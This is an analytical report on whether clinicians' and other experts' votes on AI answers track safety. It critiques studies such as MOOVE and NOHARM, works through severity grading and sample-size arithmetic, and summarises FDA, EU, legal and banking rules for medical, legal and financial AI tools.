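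Win rates based on few votes can be misleading. In MedArena, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking won 20 of 27 cardiology comparisons (74%), but 66% of comparisons across the four specialty groups it led. Some of the eight-point difference is probably luck. Partial pooling adjusts for this by moving each specialty's result towards the overall one, and moves it further when there are fewer votes. If true win rates typically vary between specialties by about five percentage points, the best estimate for cardiology is about 68%. If the 74% came from 500 votes instead, the estimate would stay close to 74%.

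Organisers should choose the groups before they see any votes. If they test 36 specialties for an unusual preference at the 5% level, they can expect about two false alarms, and they could easily invent an explanation for either. LMArena's free ranking software can give more weight to models that have had few comparisons, but the weighting does not make up for a shortage of experts in one specialty.

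Votes need to be separated more strictly by legal jurisdiction than by medical specialty. Cardiologists and neurologists may want different things from an answer, but they rely on the same facts about a drug. An answer about notice periods can be right in one US state and wrong in another, so pooling votes on legal accuracy across states could hide a tool's weakness in one of them. An organiser can reasonably pool votes on clarity and layout. For accuracy, lawyers who practise in each state should judge the answers about its law, and a state with too few votes should have no ranking.

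## Testing whether preferred answers are safe answers

When clinicians compare two answers, they usually prefer the one they also rate as safer. But a model's preference ranking is a poor guide to how often it gives harmful advice, so an organiser who needs that figure has to measure it directly. The largest study to compare preference with safety uses votes from MOOVE, a clinician-led evaluation platform. It concludes that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety, but its tables only partly support this conclusion.

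### Votes and safety scores from the same clinicians

On MOOVE, a clinician reads two anonymous answers to a medical question, picks the better one and scores both from −2 to +2 on several criteria. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Swiss technical university EPFL, analysed 26,804 votes and more than 376,000 scores from at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries.

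The study focuses on harmlessness and accuracy, and counts a score of −1 or −2 as a failure. A −2 means the answer is dangerous or materially misleading, while a −1 means it has notable problems, such as leaving out an important constraint. The most preferred model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. That figure includes both dangerous answers and answers with less serious problems, and the tables don't separate the two.

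In about 5,160 comparisons, the same clinician voted and scored both answers:

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Scores equal | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| Accuracy | 61% | 37% | 2% |

Elhassan and colleagues add the last two columns and report that 46% of votes carry no positive signal about harmlessness. But most of those votes are ties, where the two answers are equally safe and the clinician has to choose on some other ground. When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time.

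The 93% is probably too high, because a clinician who has just picked a winner may score it generously. Having different clinicians do the scoring would remove that effect. The ties also need checking, because a pair of answers counts as a tie whether both score −2 or both score +2, and a clinician who chose between two −2 answers voted for a dangerous one. In 4% of comparisons, about 200, clinicians chose the answer they themselves rated as more harmful. Reading these would be a quick way to find out what outweighed safety.

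### Preference rank and failure rate

| Model, from most to least preferred | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Also given ECG images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | Yes |
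| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | Yes |

Elhassan and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on preference by contrasting the 18.0% failure rate of the most preferred model, GPT-OSS, with the 7.2% of "a more conservative model". That model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second in preference, so close behind that GPT-OSS would win only about 52% of the decisive votes between them. The contrast shows that clinicians can like two models almost equally when one fails far more often, but not that they favour dangerous models. The third most preferred model had the lowest failure rate of all.

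A figure in the paper gives the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures as −0.61, but recalculating it from the table gives −0.06, or practically no relationship. The figure gives the rank correlation as −0.64, while the table again gives about −0.06. The paper reports 13 models and the table lists only 12, but a thirteenth could bring the rank correlation no lower than about −0.26. The figure must therefore use other data or contain a mistake.

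The meaning of −0.61 is unclear. If Elhassan and colleagues used preference scores, it would mean that preferred models fail less often, which contradicts the paper's title. If they used rank numbers, with 1 for the favourite, it would mean that preferred models fail more often.

The recalculated correlation of −0.06 is also inconclusive. With 12 models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.61 to +0.53. The models also faced different cases, because specialties chose the models relevant to their own work. Five models had to read images of ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and got most of them wrong. Without those five, the correlation is +0.22, but this deserves little weight because it is based on only seven models.

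### Where the failures occurred

Failures were much more common in some specialties than in others. The study labels an answer "dangerous" if it fails on either accuracy or harmlessness:

| Specialty | Labelled "dangerous" | Accuracy failures | Harmlessness failures | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG reading | 89.9% | 86.9% | 24.4% | 1,226 |
| Pathology | 38.2% | 36.2% | 31.2% | 1,360 |
| Reproductive health | 3.6% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2,084 |
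| Endocrinology | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 218 |
| General surgery | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41 |

The label makes the problem with ECGs look worse than it is, because clinicians rated most of the inaccurate answers as harmless. Pathology scored worse than ECGs on harmlessness alone. A hospital that saw only a model's average would still have no warning about either specialty.

The harmlessness failure rate was 22.0% on shorter cases and 36.9% on longer ones. Models rarely declined to answer, and did so at about the same rate on both. Both failure rates are higher than that of any model in the main table, where the maximum is 18.0%. An average can't exceed its largest component, so the two tables must measure different things, and Elhassan and colleagues don't explain the difference. It is plausible that longer cases lead to more failures, but the pattern doesn't hold in every specialty. In infectious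 diseases, the mean harmlessness score fell from 1.58 on short questions to −0.19 on the longest, but in geriatrics it rose from 1.04 to 1.22.

None of these rates describes everyday use. *MeditronFO* (2026), which uses MOOVE data to test medical models, describes the platform's cases as adversarial, meaning clinicians write them to expose weaknesses.

### What drove the votes, and what flipping them fixes

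To find out what clinicians were responding to, Elhassan and colleagues predicted each vote from different groups of features. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.55, predictions from "surface" features scored 0.59, and predictions from all the features together scored 0.73. They conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the preference than safety does.

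The groups must overlap heavily, because otherwise their combined result would be much higher than 0.73. The surface group includes completeness, as rated by the clinicians, as well as clarity and length. An answer about chest pain that doesn't send the patient to hospital is incomplete, and the omission could be fatal, so a doctor who votes for the more complete answer may well be voting for safety. Length is more suspect than completeness. As in JudgmentBench, winning answers tended to be longer, and the longer answers on MOOVE failed on harmlessness about twice as often as the shorter ones. Hard cases may produce both long answers and more mistakes, so length isn't necessarily the cause.

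Elhassan and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted ranking as a remedy. If a clinician prefers answer A but scores B higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the vote goes to B. They then refit the Bradley–Terry model to the corrected votes, and several AI models change rank.

Flipping removes the votes that contradict the clinician's own scores, but these are at most about 6% of the scored votes. It also creates some odd results. Suppose answer A scores 2 on harmlessness and 1 on accuracy, while answer B scores 1 on harmlessness and 2 on accuracy. If a clinician prefers A, the vote is flipped to B because B is more accurate, even though A is less harmful. A one-point difference in scores also flips a vote just as a four-point difference does.

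Flipping doesn't help when two answers are equally dangerous, because one of them still wins. The result is also a relative ranking, so a model could lead it while giving harmful answers to one question in ten. It would be simpler to exclude any model whose failure rate is above a stated limit and rank the rest by votes.

### NOHARM: counting harmful recommendations

NOHARM, built by a different team from MedArena's, measures harm without using preferences. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 real cases in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked a specialist for advice. They listed 4,249 actions that a model might recommend, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three doctors independently rated each one from 1 to 9.

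A rating of 9 means leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 means recommending it could cause severe harm. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, and 7 and 3 mild harm. Actions rated 4 to 6 are debatable and count as no harm. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. An AI judge compares each model's written plan with the list, and it agreed with doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with each other (kappa 0.80 versus 0.78).

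In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with extra medication and close monitoring. Gemini's plan is orderly and respects her wishes, so it might do reasonably well in a quick vote.

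In the revised version of July 2026, the share of plans with the potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) says the system with 2.9% was the company's own medical assistant, LiSA. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that rates among general models ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. The benchmark has since covered newer models. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) reports that Doximity's assistant beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but gives no harm rates.

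More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This is a serious problem for preference votes, because a voter can easily miss something that isn't on the page. The high share of omissions also explains why a control that recommended no action had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model.

Klaus and MacCarthy go too far in reading the results as the share of health answers that could cause severe harm. Doctors had found these cases hard enough to refer to a specialist, and Wu and colleagues warn against treating the rates as real-world event rates. The judge is also strict. It often counts an action as omitted if the model only implied it, and a doctor might fill in many of these gaps without thinking. But requiring all three doctors to agree that an error is severe lowers the rates. If each doctor independently recognises a truly severe error 90% of the time,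 all three will do so only 73% of the time.

The rates also depend on the method. In the first version, from December 2025, the best system had the potential for severe harm in about 9% of cases, and Llama 4 Maverick was one of five systems that Wu and colleagues could not statistically distinguish from it. In the revised version, Maverick is the worst general model, at 24.5%. Wu and colleagues maintain that the trends and gaps between systems are robust even if absolute scores vary, but Maverick's change in position is hard to reconcile with that.

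The first version also offers some evidence that the models people prefer are generally safer. Across the models tested, safety had a correlation of 0.64 with scores on Arena, where the public votes, probably because stronger models tend to do better on both. But that correlation leaves about 59% of the variation in safety unexplained.

Vendors already use preference in place of this kind of evidence. In the revised study, 101 doctors each wrote plans for six cases and could use any resource they liked for two of them. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that doctors had chosen its product more often than all other external chatbots combined, by 22.3% to 19.8%, and called this a leading indicator of trust. Those percentages are about 45 and 40 of 202 responses. In the same announcement, the company advised readers to be skeptical of the study's benchmark results, which ranked AMBOSS's product above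 OpenEvidence's.

Running NOHARM on a new model costs roughly $125 to $400 in computing, according to ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*. A developer can therefore repeat the test for every release, whereas few could afford to collect new expert votes each time. The 12,747 ratings by doctors were the expensive part, but they can be reused until medical practice changes.

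### Invented citations, missed clauses and wrong figures

Law has no equivalent of NOHARM. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the errors that such a test would need to catch: invented citations, law from the wrong jurisdiction, incomplete coverage and subtle mistakes in terminology. The survey found that nobody had yet systematically evaluated legal hallucination. Partial exceptions include the disputed test of a Thomson Reuters tool that Guha and colleagues cite.

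Such disputes are easier to resolve if both sides count the same thing. A citation can fail because the case doesn't exist, because it exists but doesn't support the point, or because a later court overruled it. Software can check in seconds whether a case is in a database, but a lawyer has to read the case to tell whether it supports the point. The failure rate also depends on whether it is counted per citation or per answer. If 2% of citations are invented, independently of one another, about 18% of answers with ten citations will contain at least one invented citation.

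The closest legal counterpart to MOOVE is the study by Salinas and colleagues, in which the same law professors voted on answers and flagged harmful ones. The professors preferred the AI answers and also flagged them less often, so the preferred answers were also the safer ones by this measure. But the professors were judging harm to a student's learning, and no comparable study appears to have tested for harm to a client's interests.

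NOHARM's method would transfer well to contracts. Two lawyers could list every provision in a loan agreement and grade each by the consequences of missing it. If a tool finds 95 of 100 provisions, the five it misses might all be addresses for notices, or they might include the clause that lets the lender demand immediate repayment if the borrower is sold. Counting severe omissions separately would distinguish these cases.

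In finance, wrong figures are the easiest errors to count. Companies listed in the US file their accounts with machine-readable tags, so software can compare a tool's figures with the filed ones at almost no cost. Exact matching of the kind FinanceArena uses gives an error rate but doesn't measure severity. If a company's revenue was $4.2 million, reporting $4.1 million and reporting $4.2 billion each count as one error. The closest measure of severity is the rate of "catastrophic" ratings on GDPval, but most of the occupations that rate covers are outside finance.

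### Measuring failure directly

An organiser should first write down what counts as a failure and how severe each kind is. The examples below are invented, and professionals in each field would need to replace them with their own.

| Grade | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Leaves out a routine follow-up date | Gives a citation in the wrong format | Rounds a figure incorrectly |
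| Moderate | Orders a needless test that carries some risk | Relies on a weak case and misses a better one | Misstates a profit margin in an internal note |
| Severe | Misses a fatal drug interaction | Gives the wrong deadline for an appeal | Misses a breach of a loan covenant |

Experts then grade each answer on its own, preferably before anyone votes on it, so that a preference can't influence the grade. Two experts should grade every answer independently, and a third should settle disagreements about severe failures. The organiser should publish the percentage of answers that received each grade, not an average score.

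The grades should cover omissions as well as mistakes. *IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, scores the harm from omissions in each scenario from 0 to 4. In one scenario about reducing harm, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2, while Claude Opus scored 0.0 and three other models scored 0.2. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several other scenarios, so its average across scenarios would have hidden the problem.

Ordinary questions give a model few chances to make a disastrous mistake, so the test also needs deliberately hard cases. These can be real cases that went wrong, long files with one decisive detail, or familiar questions with a fact changed. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered medical exam questions so that the correct option became "none of the other answers". The questions required the same reasoning as before, but the accuracy of some models fell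 by more than a third.

Hard cases need weighting before they can contribute to an overall rate. Suppose 2% of a hospital's questions involve dangerous drug combinations, and a tool fails severely on 5% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The rate in ordinary use is

0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%

and about half of the severe failures come from 2% of the questions. If half of the test questions were hard ones, the unweighted rate would be about 2.6%, thirteen times too high.

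### How many clean cases are enough

Finding no failures doesn't establish that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. General surgery on MOOVE had no failures in 41 answers, so its true failure rate could be as high as 7%, twice the rate observed in reproductive health. To show that a tool fails severely in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, an organiser needs about 3,000 clean cases. Every failure found raises the number:

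| Severe failures found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

The organiser has to fix the number of cases in advance, because adding more after each failure until the result looks acceptable means approving too many unsafe tools.

A test of 3,000 cases that allows no failures will also often reject tools that meet the safety limit. A tool that fails in 1 case in 2,000, half the rate the limit allows, has only a 22% chance of passing. A tool that fails in 1 case in 10,000 has a 74% chance. A longer test that allows a few failures would reject fewer of these tools, but it would cost more.

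The rule also assumes that the experts notice every severe failure. If they catch only 80%, the organiser needs 3,750 clean cases instead of 3,000. The cases must also be independent. NOHARM tests each of its 100 cases in eleven versions, making 1,100 in all, but results for versions of the same case have correlations of 0.5 to 0.85. After adjusting for this design effect, the 1,100 are equivalent to about 120 to 180 independent cases. A model with no severe errors on NOHARM could therefore still have a true severe-error rate of around 2%, even on similar cases.

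One expert working at the JudgmentBench lawyers' median speed for rubric scoring would need about 236 hours to grade 3,000 answers, which would cost roughly $30,000 at $125 an hour. Having a second expert grade every answer would double both figures. The 3,000 cases support the claim only for the mix of work they came from, so a hospital that wants the same limit for cardiology and for paediatrics needs 3,000 cases in each specialty, all free of severe failures. An organiser who can afford to grade only 300 answers can still claim a severe failure rate below 1 in 100, provided none of the 300 has a severe failure.

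## What regulators and professional rules require in each sector

None of the main rules in medicine, law or finance requires an expert-voted ranking, and ranking first would not by itself satisfy any of them. Medical regulators assess products, courts and professional bodies hold the lawyer responsible, and banking supervisors expect banks to test their own models. Grading each answer separately fits all three approaches better than voting does, but no regulator has settled how many answers need to be graded or what failure rate is acceptable.

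### Medicine: when software counts as a device

US law treats software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, unless it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains them. This guidance dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued on 6 January. To stay outside device regulation, the software must:

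1. not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as an ECG trace
2. work with medical information, such as a patient's record, published studies or treatment guidelines
3. make or support recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient
4. let that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Small changes to a tool can determine whether the FDA regulates it as a device. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It does regulate the same software if the prediction covers the next 24 hours, because a doctor in a hurry can't check the reasoning. The rules also cover insulin calculators for patients and sepsis alarms, but not drug interaction warnings for doctors.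 An assistant would become a device if its maker intended it to answer the ECG questions on MOOVE, the clinician-led evaluation platform.

The FDA's January guidance tolerates software that gives only one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The 2022 guidance was stricter. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, lists this change first. The change helps makers of narrow tools more than makers of chatbots, because a chatbot may give thousands of different recommendations and its maker can't confirm in advance that each is the only appropriate one.

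The fourth condition is the most relevant to evaluation. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, including the data they used and the results of any clinical studies. The description should let doctors tell whether the results apply to their patients. In one of the FDA's examples, a developer trains software on 100,000 mammogram cases from ten clinical sites but doesn't disclose details such as the patients' breast density and ethnicity, or whether it used separate data for development and validation. The software is therefore a device, despite the size of the dataset. An arena ranking would have the same problem, since a strength score doesn't show how a tool performs for particular groups of patients.

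Votes on how easy an answer is to verify are only weak evidence that a tool meets the fourth condition. The physicians in Real-POCQi agreed least about this quality, and they may have given credit for citations they hadn't opened. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and notes that some developers may need usability tests. A good test would plant errors in some answers and count how many of those errors doctors catch in the time they normally have.

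If a tool meets all four conditions, its maker doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it, and the hospital has to judge the evidence. The FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The decision support guidance issued three weeks later still lists a document with the same title among existing policies, with a link to the website of an international group of regulators.

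### The FDA's proposed exam for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. On its page for the paper, the FDA says that it is neither draft nor final guidance and is not intended to set out the evidence the agency expects, so it should not be treated as a standard. Comments closed on 19 October, and the FDA received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

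Few precedents are available in the meantime. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. But the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), cites an UpDoc product, cleared by the FDA in December 2025, in which a language model conducts the conversation with a fixed protocol behind it. The two accounts may differ over whether such a model counts as regulated.

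The paper sorts functions by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care carries a lot, even though both only provide information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the risk. But Covington notes that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each level of risk would require.

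Testing would begin with something like a doctor's board exam. Innolitics lists ten parts, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing consistently across groups of patients. A tool could fail for sending either too many or too few people to hospital. Developers would set the methods and pass marks in advance, and the judges would be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model.

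An arena meets few of these requirements. It has no pass mark, and voters who bring their own questions may never ask about an emergency. Real-POCQi had fixed questions and named the qualities to be judged, but OpenEvidence supplied the questions and paid the physicians, so it could be hard to call them independent. The FDA worries that models may already have seen public test questions in training, but arenas largely avoid this problem because clinicians ask new questions.

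The FDA would apply the same independence rule to AI judges. A product built on GPT-5.5 could then hardly use GPT-5.5 as its judge, which is sensible because that model strongly favoured its own answers in Real-POCQi. Innolitics suggests having people check a sample of the judge's decisions. It sells test systems that use AI judges, so it has an interest in the FDA accepting them, but the advice is sound.

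After the exam, a developer would confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The paper lists five ways to do this, in increasing order of rigour:

- run the device on past patients' data
- run it alongside real care without showing staff its output
- test it on actors trained to play patients
- have clinicians judge its output on real cases
- follow real patients in a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

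Expert-voted evaluations most resemble the fourth. The main difference is that most arenas compare AI systems with each other. The FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). An arena could make this comparison if it included clinicians' answers and graded every answer for errors as well as collecting votes.

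The FDA hasn't decided whether the "median clinician" should be a generalist or a specialist, and by definition about half of clinicians are better than the median. The agency also asks whether to test the device alone or together with a clinician. Testing them together makes more sense for a tool that a doctor will always check, since a device that is accurate on its own could still make a doctor careless.

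The FDA also asks how developers should set sample sizes. Suppose a device and a typical clinician both make serious errors in 5% of cases, and the developer wants to show that the device is no more than 2 percentage points worse. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of cases each must answer is about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470

if they answer separate sets of cases. If the device may be only 1 point worse, each must answer about 5,900. The FDA would therefore have to say how much worse a device may be before anyone could calculate how many cases to test.

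A device maker normally derives its pass marks from a detailed specification of what the product should do. In a related criticism, Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA doesn't explain how to write one for a system whose outputs vary and whose underlying model may change. Lenz argues that the specification should come before any discussion of test methods. The argument is convincing because a developer can't set a pass mark for "good advice on chest pain" without first defining the errors that matter.

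The FDA would assess the finished product and not "the foundation model standing alone", according to the paper quoted by Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. MedArena ranks general models, so a company couldn't use a model's position there as evidence for a product built on it. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model, but the device maker would still have to prove that the product works.

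The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers could repeat the exam regularly and have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs. Innolitics strongly supports this because early studies are expensive and cover only one version. The case for monitoring is good because, according to Medical Device Network, the FDA itself has acknowledged that static benchmarks aren't designed to predict how a device behaves in practice. But monitoring finds some errors only after they have reached patients, so for a tool whose errors can kill, it should add to testing before release, not replace it. Lenz also observes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in the past, even where its guidance allows it.

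Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Developers are best placed to evaluate a model's design, but they can't see how often a particular hospital's doctors overlook its errors unless the hospital shares that information.

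### Hospitals, Europe and the UK

US hospitals have some guidance on how to judge tools that the FDA doesn't review. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. It recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight, assess risk and bias, monitor quality after deployment and report safety incidents. Expert votes could help a hospital choose which tools to assess, but the guidance doesn't specify a panel of raters or a maximum error rate.

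The EU regulates more of this software than the US does. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Developers need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess devices. EU law has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check, so a tool that needs no FDA review may need a certificate in Europe. The evidence for a certificate includes a clinical evaluation of the product for its intended purpose, which a ranking of general models can't replace.

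The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for medical AI that needs this outside assessment. Developers of such "high-risk" systems must manage risks, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a figure. It originally set the high-risk rules to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Developers should check the current legal text before planning around these dates.

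In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software. Its AI Airlock programme lets developers work with the regulator on difficult questions about evidence, such as how to test a system that sometimes invents facts. Taking part does not give a product regulatory approval. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

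### Law: the lawyer answers for the work

A company can generally sell a legal AI tool to US law firms without showing any regulator that it works. The duties fall on the lawyers who use it, and the American Bar Association set them out in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, and the states enforce their own professional rules, but most of those rules follow the association's model.

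Under the opinion, lawyers must understand a tool's abilities and limits well enough to use it competently. They must protect clients' information, supervise colleagues who use AI and check what they submit to a court. How much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal work may need less, especially if the lawyer has used it successfully before.

The opinion leaves some room for evaluation. In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read every contract in full if they have already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. The opinion doesn't say how large the smaller set should be. If a lawyer has 1,000 contracts, checks a random 30 and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 9.5%, or around 90 wrong summaries among the other 970. If the lawyer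 checks 300 and finds no errors, the upper limit is about 1%, or seven of the remaining 700. A lawyer who wants to rely on this example should therefore decide how many errors the client could tolerate before choosing how many contracts to check.

A ranking from an arena such as Certera could help a firm decide which tools to try. It wouldn't replace the firm's own checks, because the voters saw different documents from the firm's and may have preferred the winner for its style.

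Courts have been strict with lawyers who submit unchecked work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them when questioned. In June 2025, the High Court in London considered a claim in which 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The court warned that lawyers who submit false material could face regulatory action or contempt proceedings. A lawyer in that position would gain little by showing that experts had ranked the tool first, because the duty is to check the authorities.

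Sanctions mostly punish the errors that are easiest to find. An opponent or a judge can discover in minutes that a cited case doesn't exist, but if a tool misses the best argument or a clause in a contract, the client may never find out. The number of sanctions is therefore a poor measure of how often legal AI fails, and the threat of sanctions gives lawyers more reason to check citations than to look for omissions.

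England has come closer to approving an AI service. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The regulator sought assurances about quality checks, confidentiality, conflicts of interest and the risk of the AI inventing information. The system can't propose case law, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain responsible for its work.

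The regulator authorised a firm rather than a piece of software, and relied largely on limits to what the software can do. Blocking case law is an effective way to prevent invented cases because it doesn't depend on estimating how often they occur. It doesn't prevent wrong dates or amounts in a claim, so the software still needs testing for those errors. The regulator's announcement gave no error rate for the system.

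The EU's AI Act also places few requirements on lawyers' tools. It classes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law as high-risk, but not the same kind of tool when a law firm uses it. Guha and colleagues' proposal for public benchmarking would give lawyers better evidence when choosing a tool, but it would not create a legal standard.

### Finance: the institution tests its own models

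US banks followed the model risk guidance known as SR 11-7 for fifteen years, but it is no longer the current standard for a bank's AI. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026.

In a footnote to the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the regulators also exclude generative AI and AI agents, including the systems discussed here, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect banks to use their existing risk management to choose suitable controls for these tools. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

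SR 26-2 is nevertheless a useful guide to how bank supervisors think about evidence. Validation has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data.
- **Outcomes analysis:** the bank compares the model's outputs with what later happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** the bank checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

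The people who challenge a model need enough expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. The regulators care more about the rigour of a review than about which department does it. A bank should normally validate a model before first using it. If it urgently needs the model sooner, it should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. The same principles apply to vendors' models, even when their code and data are secret.

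An expert-voted ranking could contribute a little to the first part, because the regulators mention comparison with other models as a way to assess a design that is hard to examine directly. It can't provide outcomes analysis. Ten credit officers may agree that a report on a borrower is excellent, and the borrower may still default. When a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the regulators recommend checking the quality of that judgement against actual outcomes, and the same check would suit the experts in an arena.

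Outcomes can take a long time to arrive. If a bank uses a tool to assess 1,000 small businesses and 2% default within a year, it will have only 20 defaults to study. That number is consistent with a true default rate from about 1.2% to 3.1%, so a modest improvement in the tool would be hard to detect. Experts can rate 1,000 reports in weeks, which makes their ratings valuable early on. The bank should later check whether the reports experts rated highly also led to better lending decisions.

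A bank can check a tool's work on some tasks without years of data. For example, if the tool lists the financial covenants in a loan agreement, the bank can compare the list with the agreement. It should do this for a random sample of agreements before using the tool, and again after each update.

SR 26-2, the formal guidance on models, excludes generative AI, but bank examiners are asking about it, so a bank can expect questions about a chatbot. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that questions about AI had become part of routine examinations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has also given its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The framework (OCC, 2026) covers uses from credit decisions to customer service and sorts systems into tiers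 by risk. Its components include testing, performance monitoring, vendor risk and independent challenge.

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group has also published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of which are too small to be the main audience for SR 26-2.

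The federal rules may change again. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the three agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Banks with good evidence on expert ratings would have a chance to influence any changes.

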